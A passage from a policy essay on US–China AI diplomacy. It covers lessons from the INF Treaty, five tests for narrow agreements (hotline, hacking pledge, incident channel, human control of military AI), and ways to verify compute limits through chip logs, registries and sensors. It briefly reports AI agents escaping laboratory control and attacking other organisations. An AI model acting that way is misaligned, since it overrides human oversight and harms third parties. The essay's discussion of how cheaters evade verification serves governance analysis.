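Thirty years after the treaty, the United States tried a smaller version of the same approach and failed. In 2014 it accused Russia, which had inherited the Soviet obligations, of testing a banned cruise missile. In 2017 the Trump administration tried to press Russia into complying by threatening to compete. In New Paradigms Forum's *The INF Treaty’s Two Ghosts*, an American official recalls meeting the Russian ambassador that November to make sure Moscow understood the threat. Members of Congress proposed authorising $58 million for initial work on an equivalent American missile.

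Russia kept the missile. According to the Department of Defense, the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019, after giving the six months' notice the treaty required. Nelson (2019), in *The death of the INF Treaty has lessons for arms control*, also records that American efforts to persuade Russia failed.

The 2017 threat was much weaker than NATO's. In 1979 five European governments were preparing to host a known number of missiles by a known date, while the 2017 threat was only early research on a missile that no ally had agreed to host. The treaty was also less useful to Moscow and Washington by then, because it bound only them, and other states, including China, had built up the kinds of missiles it banned. The treaty had no end date, but its inspection rights expired in 2001. Inspectors might have missed Russia's new missile anyway, since they could visit only declared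 and former sites.

### Proposals for an AI dual track

In AI Frontiers, Miles Brundage and Grace Werner call for a "dual-track strategy" on AI in which the United States competes with China while cooperating with it to prevent catastrophe. They don't mention NATO, and their proposal is closer to the Harmel Report. They want Washington to reassure Beijing that American AI is not meant to undermine its rule, and they want promises to be verifiable, probably by tracking the use of compute. But they propose no deadline and no threat that Washington would drop in return for a deal.

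Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China under Biden, puts much more weight on pressure. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing won't bargain in good faith while it thinks it can catch up. He would close the gaps in the chip controls and extend the American lead from eight months to between 18 and 24. He expects that Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep an agreement for fear that Washington would catch them cheating. Talks could start now, but they would cover only safety, and export controls would not be negotiable.

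Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official for AI policy, also argues from leverage. In Townhall (2026), he says the first American–Chinese talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing because the United States had no leverage, and that it has some now. This is doubtful, because Washington had been restricting China's access to advanced chips for 19 months before the Geneva meeting. McGuire recalls that the American side sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while the Chinese side sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls. The controls clearly bothered Beijing, but it had no sign of how it could get them lifted.

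In late 2026, Washington still has two tracks, as NATO did, but no connection between them. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September has no means of verification or enforcement, and War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) concludes that the channel is not a form of arms control.

### What carries over to AI

Some of NATO's method would suit AI, though other parts would carry over badly. The United States could keep an offer open for years without relying on China to accept it, as NATO did with the Soviet Union until Gorbachev came to power. It would also need its allies to hold firm, as NATO did when it planned to base missiles in five countries, including the Netherlands. The Netherlands and Japan now make some of the most important chipmaking tools.

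| | NATO's missiles | American AI |
|---|---|---|
| What a deal would limit | Missiles that inspectors could count | Software that people can copy, and chips that are easier to count |
| Who controls it | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| What the United States would give up | Missiles it had not yet deployed when it made the offer | Part of a lead that it means to keep |
| What would protect each side after a deal | Thousands of longer-range nuclear weapons | Perhaps very little, if one side secretly built superintelligence |
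| What happens if talks fail | NATO deploys a fixed number of missiles | A race with no obvious end |

Sullivan points out that missiles and warheads have signatures that inspectors can detect, while it is far harder to count algorithms or work out everything that one can do. Governments may be able to check chips and data centres instead, but that raises separate technical questions. Holding back a new AI model would also cost its owner sales, whereas scrapping a Pershing II cost the American economy next to nothing.

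Reagan could promise to cancel the missiles because his government owned them. A president who promised Beijing that an American company would not train a certain model would need the company's cooperation or the legal power to stop the training. China's government has more control over its companies but could face a milder version of the same problem.

Moscow and Washington could also give up these missiles because each still had its long-range nuclear weapons, which Bohlen and colleagues call "strategic insurance". RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) proposes a similarly limited deal, which would cover only superintelligence and leave the United States and China free to compete in everything from drug discovery to drone warfare. But medium-range missiles were among the weapons that the superpowers could most easily do without. A deal on superintelligence might leave neither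 country with any such insurance, which is why Aschenbrenner thinks the deal would be too tempting to break.

The lack of a bargaining chip may be the biggest obstacle. Bohlen and colleagues doubted in 2012 that NATO could repeat its success even on Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, because it had nothing comparable to the missiles of the 1980s to offer. In AI, the United States has plenty that China wants but doesn't want to give it up. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could add to a state's power, which is why many Americans would refuse to trade any of it away. McGuire does expect an eventual agreement to put "modest constraints" on American AI, but he doesn't say what they would be.

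Suppose the United States values keeping a two-year lead at 7 and limits that bind both countries at 5. It would then reject the deal it claimed to want, and a Chinese government that suspected this would have no reason to make concessions. If American officials decided that racing was dangerous enough to lower the value of the lead to 4, the offer would become credible. An AI dual track therefore depends on how seriously *Washington* takes catastrophic risk, and on whether Beijing can tell.

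Beijing already has doubts. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’* accepts the principle of reciprocal limits but warns that Americans could use the language of arms control to make their technological advantage permanent. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists think Moscow's concessions in arms talks contributed to its decline. The Soviet Union collapsed four years after Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. Some Americans remember the treaty as a triumph, but Chinese officials probably see it as a warning, so it might be wise not to name a policy towards China after it.

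Waiting is also dangerous in a different way, because AI systems improve every few months, while NATO's missiles, once in place, did not become more powerful during the talks. If the United States builds faster to gain leverage, it may increase the risk the talks are meant to reduce.

To follow the 1979 decision more closely, Washington would threaten a step that it had not yet taken and could safely take. A crash programme to build superintelligence would frighten Beijing, but if the programme might end in loss of control, the United States should not want to carry out the threat, and Chinese leaders might guess this. Tighter restrictions on chipmaking tools would be a better threat. Washington could announce when they would begin and which verified limits on Chinese AI would cancel them, and it could accept the result if Beijing refused.

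## Which narrow agreements are worth having if China signs in bad faith?

A *narrow agreement*, an understanding limited to one risk or practice, can take a single afternoon, while NATO waited eight years for its treaty and for a Soviet leader who wanted one. The American and Chinese presidents have reached several narrow agreements on AI since 2024. None provides for inspections, so American officials have to ask what each would be worth if China never meant to keep it.

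### Five tests

A narrow agreement is worth having, even with a partner who may be lying, if it passes five tests:

1. Each country gains by complying.
2. The United States would notice cheating, or the cheating would do little harm.
3. The agreement gives China no dangerous capability that it lacked.
4. It does not lead the United States to drop its own defences.
5. It still helps if only one country keeps it.

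Say the United States gains *G* points if China keeps an agreement and loses *L* points if China breaks it, compared with having no agreement. Signing is worthwhile if the probability that China complies is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). With the invented scores used earlier, the threshold for choosing restraint on trust over racing was about 57 percent. An agreement that gains only 3 points if China keeps it but loses 0.2 if China breaks it has a threshold of about 6 percent. China is more likely to comply if it gains by doing so, and the other tests keep *L* small.

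People judging an agreement can easily forget to compare it with having no agreement. If China let a computer launch its nuclear missiles, the result could be a catastrophe, but China's having promised not to do so would make things worse only if Americans had relied on the promise. Someone who blames the agreement for the whole catastrophe will reject almost any deal about a serious danger.

The tests can show that an agreement is safe to sign, but not that it is useful. A promise to do what both governments would have done anyway passes them easily but may change nothing.

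### A hotline, a hacking pledge and a ban on germ weapons

Three older agreements show how the tests work with a real opponent.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the State Department took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The following June, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter line between their capitals. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were joining the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours.

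Soviet leaders also lied on the hotline. When President Jimmy Carter used it in December 1979 to protest the invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet help, and Carter said publicly that this was untrue. The lie did the United States little harm because Carter had other sources of information. The hotline passes all five tests, largely because it requires little of either government.

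China's record with crisis hotlines is less encouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. An unanswered call does little harm unless American crisis plans rely on an answer.

The agreement on hacking required more. In September 2015 President Barack Obama and Xi pledged that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. Washington had signaled that it was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies, so Xi had a reason to agree even if he did not object to the thefts.

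The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups of hackers it believed were based in China. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), it reported that their active intrusions had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement and soon after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. China was also reorganising its armed forces, and some of the remaining hackers may have become harder to spot. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, although he also said that attacks had fallen dramatically since 2015.

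The pledge probably helped for a while. American companies kept defending their networks, and outsiders could detect at least some of the cheating. The pledge was weakest on the first test, because China benefited from complying mainly when it feared sanctions. By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, and Beijing had less to lose by breaking its word.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed much more seriously. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no routine inspections. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The secret programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped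 from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments grasped the programme's size only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

Cheating was hard to detect and very dangerous, so the convention clearly fails the second test. It does better on the fifth. President Richard Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, because he thought the United States didn't need them. So even though the Soviets cheated, the United States didn't lose a weapon it would otherwise have kept, and the ban still discouraged other countries from building biological weapons. A secret AI project might be as hard to find as Biopreparat was, but few Americans would give up frontier AI as readily as Nixon gave up those weapons.

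### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Society called this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

Accounts differ on how much the presidents promised. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says the presidents also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems. That would be a much bigger commitment, and it isn't in the White House's account of the meeting. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls a complete ban on AI in these systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead, so its researchers probably don't think Xi has already accepted a ban.

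The narrower version allows AI a large role. Software could report an incoming attack, rank the possible responses and show a president that he has six minutes to choose one. The decision would still count as human even if he approved the top suggestion without time to question it.

Even so, the statement does well on the tests. No leader wants a machine that can start a nuclear war without him, and Xi, who insists on the party's control of the army, probably wants one less than most. The United States couldn't easily detect a violation, but it would gain nothing by automating its own launch decisions in reply. Its 2022 nuclear policy already required a human "in the loop", so the United States gave up nothing by agreeing to the statement in Lima. The statement is harmless if China is insincere, and otherwise gives officials a starting point for discussing warning and targeting software,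 where an accident seems more likely to begin.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Beijing was the first to announce the current talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed to them in Beijing, while Washington, as Asia Society noted, had issued no parallel statement. After the September summit both governments published texts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, quotes them:

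| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

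The two texts match closely except in what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports, however, that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Neither text commits either country to more than talking and setting up the channel. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each country would tell the other.

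The two presidents also described the dialogue's purpose differently. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. On that account, the dialogue would have nothing to restrain. Xi said at the White House that AI development must always stay under human control.

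China could find the talks useful even if it is insincere. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the earlier official talks on AI largely as a way to steady relations with Washington, as it had once seen climate talks, while the American side treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. If that is still true, China might attend every meeting while relations are good and cancel when they worsen. Cancellations would do little damage to the dialogue but serious damage to the incident channel, which the two countries would need most during a crisis. This is another reason to keep the channel separate from political disputes.

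VOA asked several specialists what the channel might be for. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could be one trigger. Kyle Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack and an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal would both meet Triolo's threshold, but perhaps not Chan's. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separated accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said that anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

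The channel is useful to the United States mainly because it can help even if China never sends an honest message. American laboratories have already lost control of agents that attacked other organisations. If the next target were a Chinese bank, Beijing might conclude that the American government had ordered the attack. A prompt American warning could prevent retaliation.

How much a warning helps depends on what it contains. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the attack on the bank was deliberate. She expects a message calling it an accident if it was one, but thinks a deliberate attacker would send the same message 60 percent of the time. After reading it, she should put the chance of a deliberate attack at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or about 38 percent. Suppose the message also explains how to stop the agent, which she would expect after an accident but only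 10 percent of the time after a deliberate attack. The chance then falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9 percent. These numbers are invented, but the two governments should probably agree in advance to include practical instructions and not just a denial.

A dishonest China could also abuse the channel. If its military hackers shut down an American port, it could claim that an experimental agent had escaped. This would hurt the United States only if it accepted the claim without investigating. American officials should treat a Chinese message as a lead to check, much as Carter treated Brezhnev's, and should make clear that calling an incident an accident doesn't rule out an American response.

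Washington can't warn Beijing about an accident it hasn't heard of, so Triolo thinks both governments first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents. They also need technical staff. According to Asia Society, the Geneva channel collapsed after the change of American president mainly because it had relied on diplomats and White House generalists. It finds that neither country yet has an institution with both the expertise to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results. The incident channel passes all five tests in principle, but it won't do much until the two governments decide who answers it.

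### Humans in military decisions

The newest understanding is also the hardest to define precisely. On 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a human role in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". According to VOA, the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

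China's account of the meeting is vaguer. Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), which relies on Xinhua, reports Xi's call for human control of AI but mentions no agreement on military decisions. Xi may have said more in private, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific promise. Trump was even less specific, referring to "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

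Bessent gave two versions in the same interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and also that it should not act alone in "major military actions". The difference matters in a war. Planning a bombing campaign takes days or weeks, so a person can approve the start of one without slowing it down. But a ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. If American crews followed the agreement and waited for approval while Chinese crews didn't, Americans could die.

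Unlike the broad version, the narrow version helps even if only one country complies, because the United States has its own reasons not to let software start a war. Cheating on either would be almost impossible to detect, since a Chinese officer pressing a button looks the same whether he has thought about the decision or is following a machine's advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He would like both countries to work out specific scenarios in which an AI error could start or prolong a war, which would be a useful task for the new dialogue.

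China also has reasons to doubt the United States. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones. He could do this while keeping humans in charge of major decisions, but China would have as much trouble verifying that as the United States has verifying the same about China.

| Understanding | If China is sincere | If China is insincere |
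|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use, November 2024 | A basis for rules on warning and targeting software | Nothing lost, since the United States would keep human control anyway |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Each government learns what the other fears and how it tests models | Cordial meetings, and some chance for China to gather information |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Quick warnings in both directions | American warnings still help, while Chinese ones may be late or false |
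| Military decisions, November 2026 | A start on defining limits | Harmless if it covers only major operations, dangerous if it slows American defences |

### Terrorists, safety tests and stolen models

An agreement against terrorist misuse would do best on the tests. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that in September Xi told Trump the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Asia Society suggests that technical exchanges start with the risk of AI helping someone make biological, nuclear or radiological weapons, because neither country wants that ability to spread. The United States has some experience to offer. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks and worked with the company on filters that detect dangerous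 requests.

Each government could promise to have its companies test whether new models help people design weapons, and block that help. Both gain from complying, and the United States would want its own companies to do this anyway. Cheating would also be unusually easy to notice, because American testers can download an open-weight Chinese model and see whether it refuses such requests. The governments should exchange only general categories of forbidden help, because a complete list of what a model must never explain would be useful to somebody designing a weapon.

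Hacking by terrorists and criminals is a harder subject. Asia Society points to recent revelations of Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure, which make it awkward to discuss with Beijing how Americans would defend that infrastructure.

Bessent also wants to share methods for testing models. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says he expects the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. Whether this is wise depends on what he means by best practices. Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which joint work on AI safety could go wrong. It could make the most advanced AI in the world more capable, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival an opportunity to do damage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They then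 look for these dangers in four areas of research:

| Area | Most serious danger | How suitable for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | A hidden flaw that lets one country fake compliance, or inspectors who learn too much | More suitable |
| Shared protocols and best practices | Standards that favour one country's companies | More suitable |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computing power | Misuse of the computing power, or tampering | Less suitable |
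| Methods for evaluating models | Techniques that reveal or improve dangerous abilities | Less suitable |

Their example from evaluation is the instruction to "think step by step". Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, and this phrase improved results on many tasks. Developers then built it into their products. Sharing a test for bias or false statements would carry much less risk than sharing one for cyberattacks. An executive order of June 2026 already rules out sharing some of the sensitive material, because it makes the US government's benchmark for advanced cyber abilities classified.

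Bucknall and colleagues reached these judgements by reasoning through each area, without a record of what happened when rivals tried to cooperate in it. They assessed only the risks and left the benefits to later research, which is a significant gap because the safest areas may also be the least useful. Protocols, for example, are safe to share mainly because both countries already know what is in them. A common definition of an AI incident is useful as well as safe, since agreeing on one reveals almost nothing and the channel can't work well without it.

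The standard precedent for sharing safety technology is the *permissive action link*, a device that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs, which were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. The Soviet Union was a rival with good reason to seek American secrets, but both countries were safer if neither launched a weapon by accident.

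Safer technology can also encourage its owner to take more risks. RAND recalls that American officials refused to share the same device with Pakistan because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch if it had more control over them. The problem could be worse with AI. If American methods made Chinese AI systems more reliable, the Chinese armed forces might give those systems jobs they would otherwise have left to people. RAND also mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The method can teach a model to respect freedom or to follow Communist Party ideology. RAND therefore thinks Washington would be safer discussing risk management and incident reporting. China's AI rules already require some form of incident reporting, so Americans might also learn from the discussions.

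There are two very different possible agreements on securing models. In one, the countries would develop common standards for protecting model weights from theft. Bucknall and colleagues think they could do this without revealing any company's actual defences, much as countries already share encryption standards. The United States would benefit if terrorists found it harder to steal a powerful Chinese model. But many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. The standards would start to matter if Chinese companies kept their most dangerous models private.

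The other agreement would be a promise not to steal each other's models, like the 2015 pledge on trade secrets. It would be less valuable than that pledge even if China kept it about as well, because a single copy of a model's weights may be all that China needs, whereas a trade secret is only one of many. Suppose Chinese hackers make 20 attempts on an American laboratory, each with a 10 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 percent. If a pledge cuts the number of attempts to two, the chance falls to 19 percent. But if those two attempts come from Beijing's best teams, and each has a 50 percent chance, the figure is still 75 percent. The promise would be worth having only if American laboratories kept guarding their models as if China had never made it.

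### Do empty deals make Washington careless?

Critics can argue that such an agreement does harm even if it gives China nothing. On this view, the public relaxes and Congress moves on after a president announces a success, so Americans protect themselves less well than they would have without the agreement.

The whole case for narrow agreements could fail if signing them leads Washington to drop other defences. Take the agreement that gained 3 points if China kept it and lost 0.2 if China didn't. Suppose the dropped defences were worth 5 points against a dishonest China. The loss then rises to 5.2, and the chance of Chinese compliance needed to justify signing rises from 6 percent to about 63 percent. An agreement that is harmless in itself would then require more confidence in China than restraint on trust did.

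The November understanding shows how this might happen. Bessent has presented it as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. Frudd reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability as the American armed forces adopt AI, and that neither has passed. A senator who wanted to avoid voting on them could now say that Trump and Xi had dealt with the problem. If this stopped the bills, the United States would have given up a possible law for an unwritten promise whose content is unclear.

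But an agreement doesn't always make a government careless. The United States kept its missiles after the hotline was set up, and its prosecutors went on charging Chinese hackers after the 2015 agreement. Governments can also be careless without an agreement. For most of the two years before the September summit, the United States had no working AI channel with China, and it still didn't require laboratories to report serious accidents. I think the objection is strongest against agreements that sound as though they solve a problem, like a promise to keep humans in charge. It is weaker against a channel for accidents, because nobody would set one up unless they expected accidents.

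Washington can also make the mistake less likely. It could say publicly what an agreement doesn't cover and set a date for reviewing it, so that officials don't spend years counting a channel that doesn't work as an achievement. It could test the incident channel with unannounced exercises, as the superpowers tested the hotline with routine messages, and tell Congress how long Beijing took to reply. It could also pair each promise with an American measure that makes sense even if China is lying. For example, it could pair the channel with incident reporting in the United States, and the understanding on military decisions with Kelly's bills.

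## How far can verification replace trust?

A limit on frontier AI would be harder to police than an incident channel, because cheating could bring large gains and be hard to detect. *Verification* means checking that a party is keeping an agreement without relying on its word. If American officials could verify a limit well enough, they could accept it without first deciding whether China was sincere.

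Suppose the United States and China promised not to train any model with more than a set number of *FLOP*, the arithmetic operations that go into training. Each country's inspectors would need to know where the other's AI chips were, what the chips were computing, and whether there were more of them in hidden data centres. Examining the finished models would not be enough. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that scientists still understand models' inner workings too poorly to prove much about them to another party, and that checking compute is more promising.

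*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cheater will cheat where checks are weakest. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations in declared data centres but only 20 percent in hidden ones, a government that wanted to cheat would use a hidden data centre and face a 20 percent chance of getting caught.

### From chip logs to draft treaties

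Many of today's proposals build on Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). Training a large model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and Shavit's system has to catch only one of them. It works in three steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and records a *hash*, a short code that in practice only that snapshot could produce.
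2. The chips' owner keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors check that the transcript really leads to the snapshots.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so inspectors have a full list from which to choose a random sample to examine.

If a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses about 4,000 of them for a year, inspectors who examine 60 chips at random have a 0.96⁶⁰, or about 9 percent, chance of missing all 4,000. But a training run the size of the one for GPT-3, a model from 2020, would need only ten H100s (the Nvidia chip that preceded the H200) for a year, and inspectors would have to examine about 24,000 chips to have a 90 percent chance of finding one of the ten. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International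 Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Shavit presented this as a design with unsolved problems. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and inspectors have no simple way to tell whether a chip is training a model or simulating the climate. A cheater who finishes a forbidden model can copy it undetectably and run it on gaming hardware.

Draft treaties soon followed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would probably cause human extinction, published a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require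 approval and monitoring for those above 10²², and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the training compute the ban would allow. The ban might last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government wants such a deal yet, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

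### Where are the chips?

A chip registry would list the owners and locations of AI chips above a certain speed. New chips are the easiest to register because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines.

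Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. Even China's total is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many chips Chinese buyers have obtained by any route, and a companion article estimates the total from what Chinese models need. An official international registry is still only a proposal, and it would depend increasingly on records that Beijing controls as Chinese factories make more of the country's chips.

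Software can also check where a registered chip is, as long as the chip is plugged in. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the question, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, and therefore outside mainland China, because no signal travels faster than light. Delaying the reply only makes the chip seem farther away. To make it seem closer, the owner would have to extract the secret key that identifies the chip and use it to reply from a machine in the permitted place.

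*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the software version of this method as feasible in the near term, but says that versions built into tamper-resistant hardware need more research. Nvidia already offers an optional reporting service. According to *5G CATS* (2026), such systems only report whether a chip has left its permitted region and leave any response to regulators or exporters.

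The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported American AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. IAPS suggests that enforcing export controls could serve as a trial for later AI agreements. Chinese officials may be less keen on this idea. A page from Fudan University in Shanghai discusses the bill alongside the possibility that Washington will monitor how buyers use their chips throughout the chips' lifetimes. If Beijing first encounters location checks as a way to enforce American restrictions, it may be slower to accept them in an agreement that binds both countries.

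### What are the chips computing?

Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, check serial numbers and wiring, and install cameras and seals. Scher and his co-authors don't think remote checks are reliable enough, so they would give inspectors continuous physical access at first. Nuclear inspectors have long done similar work, but no government yet inspects a rival's AI data centres. A visitor can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, so inspections mainly protect the other checks from tampering. If doubts remain, inspectors can insist that the owner switch the chips off, and then make sure they stay off.

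Inspections also risk exposing the host country's secrets. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would be close to the models that Washington most wants to protect. Shavit suggests removing the parts that store sensitive data before moving the sampled chips to a neutral site.

Inspectors could learn more from training records than from a visit. In Shavit's system, they would recompute parts of a run to check its transcript, using methods that keep the data and the model secret. Honest runs don't always repeat exactly, so inspectors have to allow for small differences, and a cheater might use that allowance to pass off a forged transcript. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) sets out a protocol for a simpler situation, in which a customer doubts that a cloud company did the work it charged for. The company records and hashes the values that enter and leave each block of the model,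 and the customer recomputes a block inside a protected part of a processor. A government with its own engineers and unlimited access to its chips would be much harder to guard against than a dishonest cloud company.

Inspectors could also tap the network. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model together than when they only answer users' questions. A device on the cables could record this traffic, and inspectors could compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes such a device, but the design is so far only schematic. The device would fail if a cable were left untapped or if a hidden flaw let one country alter the recordings. Both governments would therefore have to examine it before either could trust it.

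Power sensors are a little further along. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current an H200 GPU drew while it trained models, answered queries and did unrelated work. The recordings include training hidden inside declared query-answering, which inspectors would have to detect. This is a prototype tested on laboratory hardware. The owner of thousands of chips could run useless calculations to disguise the pattern, and small violations could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

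Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified with chip logs, network taps and sensors. But they expect capable cheaters to evade these methods until engineers make substantial progress and other experts have tried to break the resulting systems.

### Are there hidden data centres?

Every method so far works only at sites the inspectors know about. The size of site they would have to find depends on the limit they are enforcing. Shavit's figures credit an H100 with about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100 of them running at full speed would take about four months to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Looser limits require a cheater to hide more chips:

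| Limit broken in about four months | H100s needed | What might give the site away |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 | Almost nothing, since they fit in a 12-metre container |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers, which hospitals and supermarkets also have |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 100,000 | A demand for about 130 megawatts of power |

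Real training runs reach only part of a chip's top speed, so a cheater would need more time or more chips. Still, the table shows that although a stricter limit keeps models further from dangerous abilities, a cheater can break it from a much smaller building.

Satellites can already find large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that spotted every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, about the size of the 10,000-chip site, but missed all the smaller ones. Satellites can also catch false claims about known sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, didn't match what companies had announced.

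Electricity records are of limited use for finding hidden data centers. A 10-megawatt data center uses power steadily day and night, but so do paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

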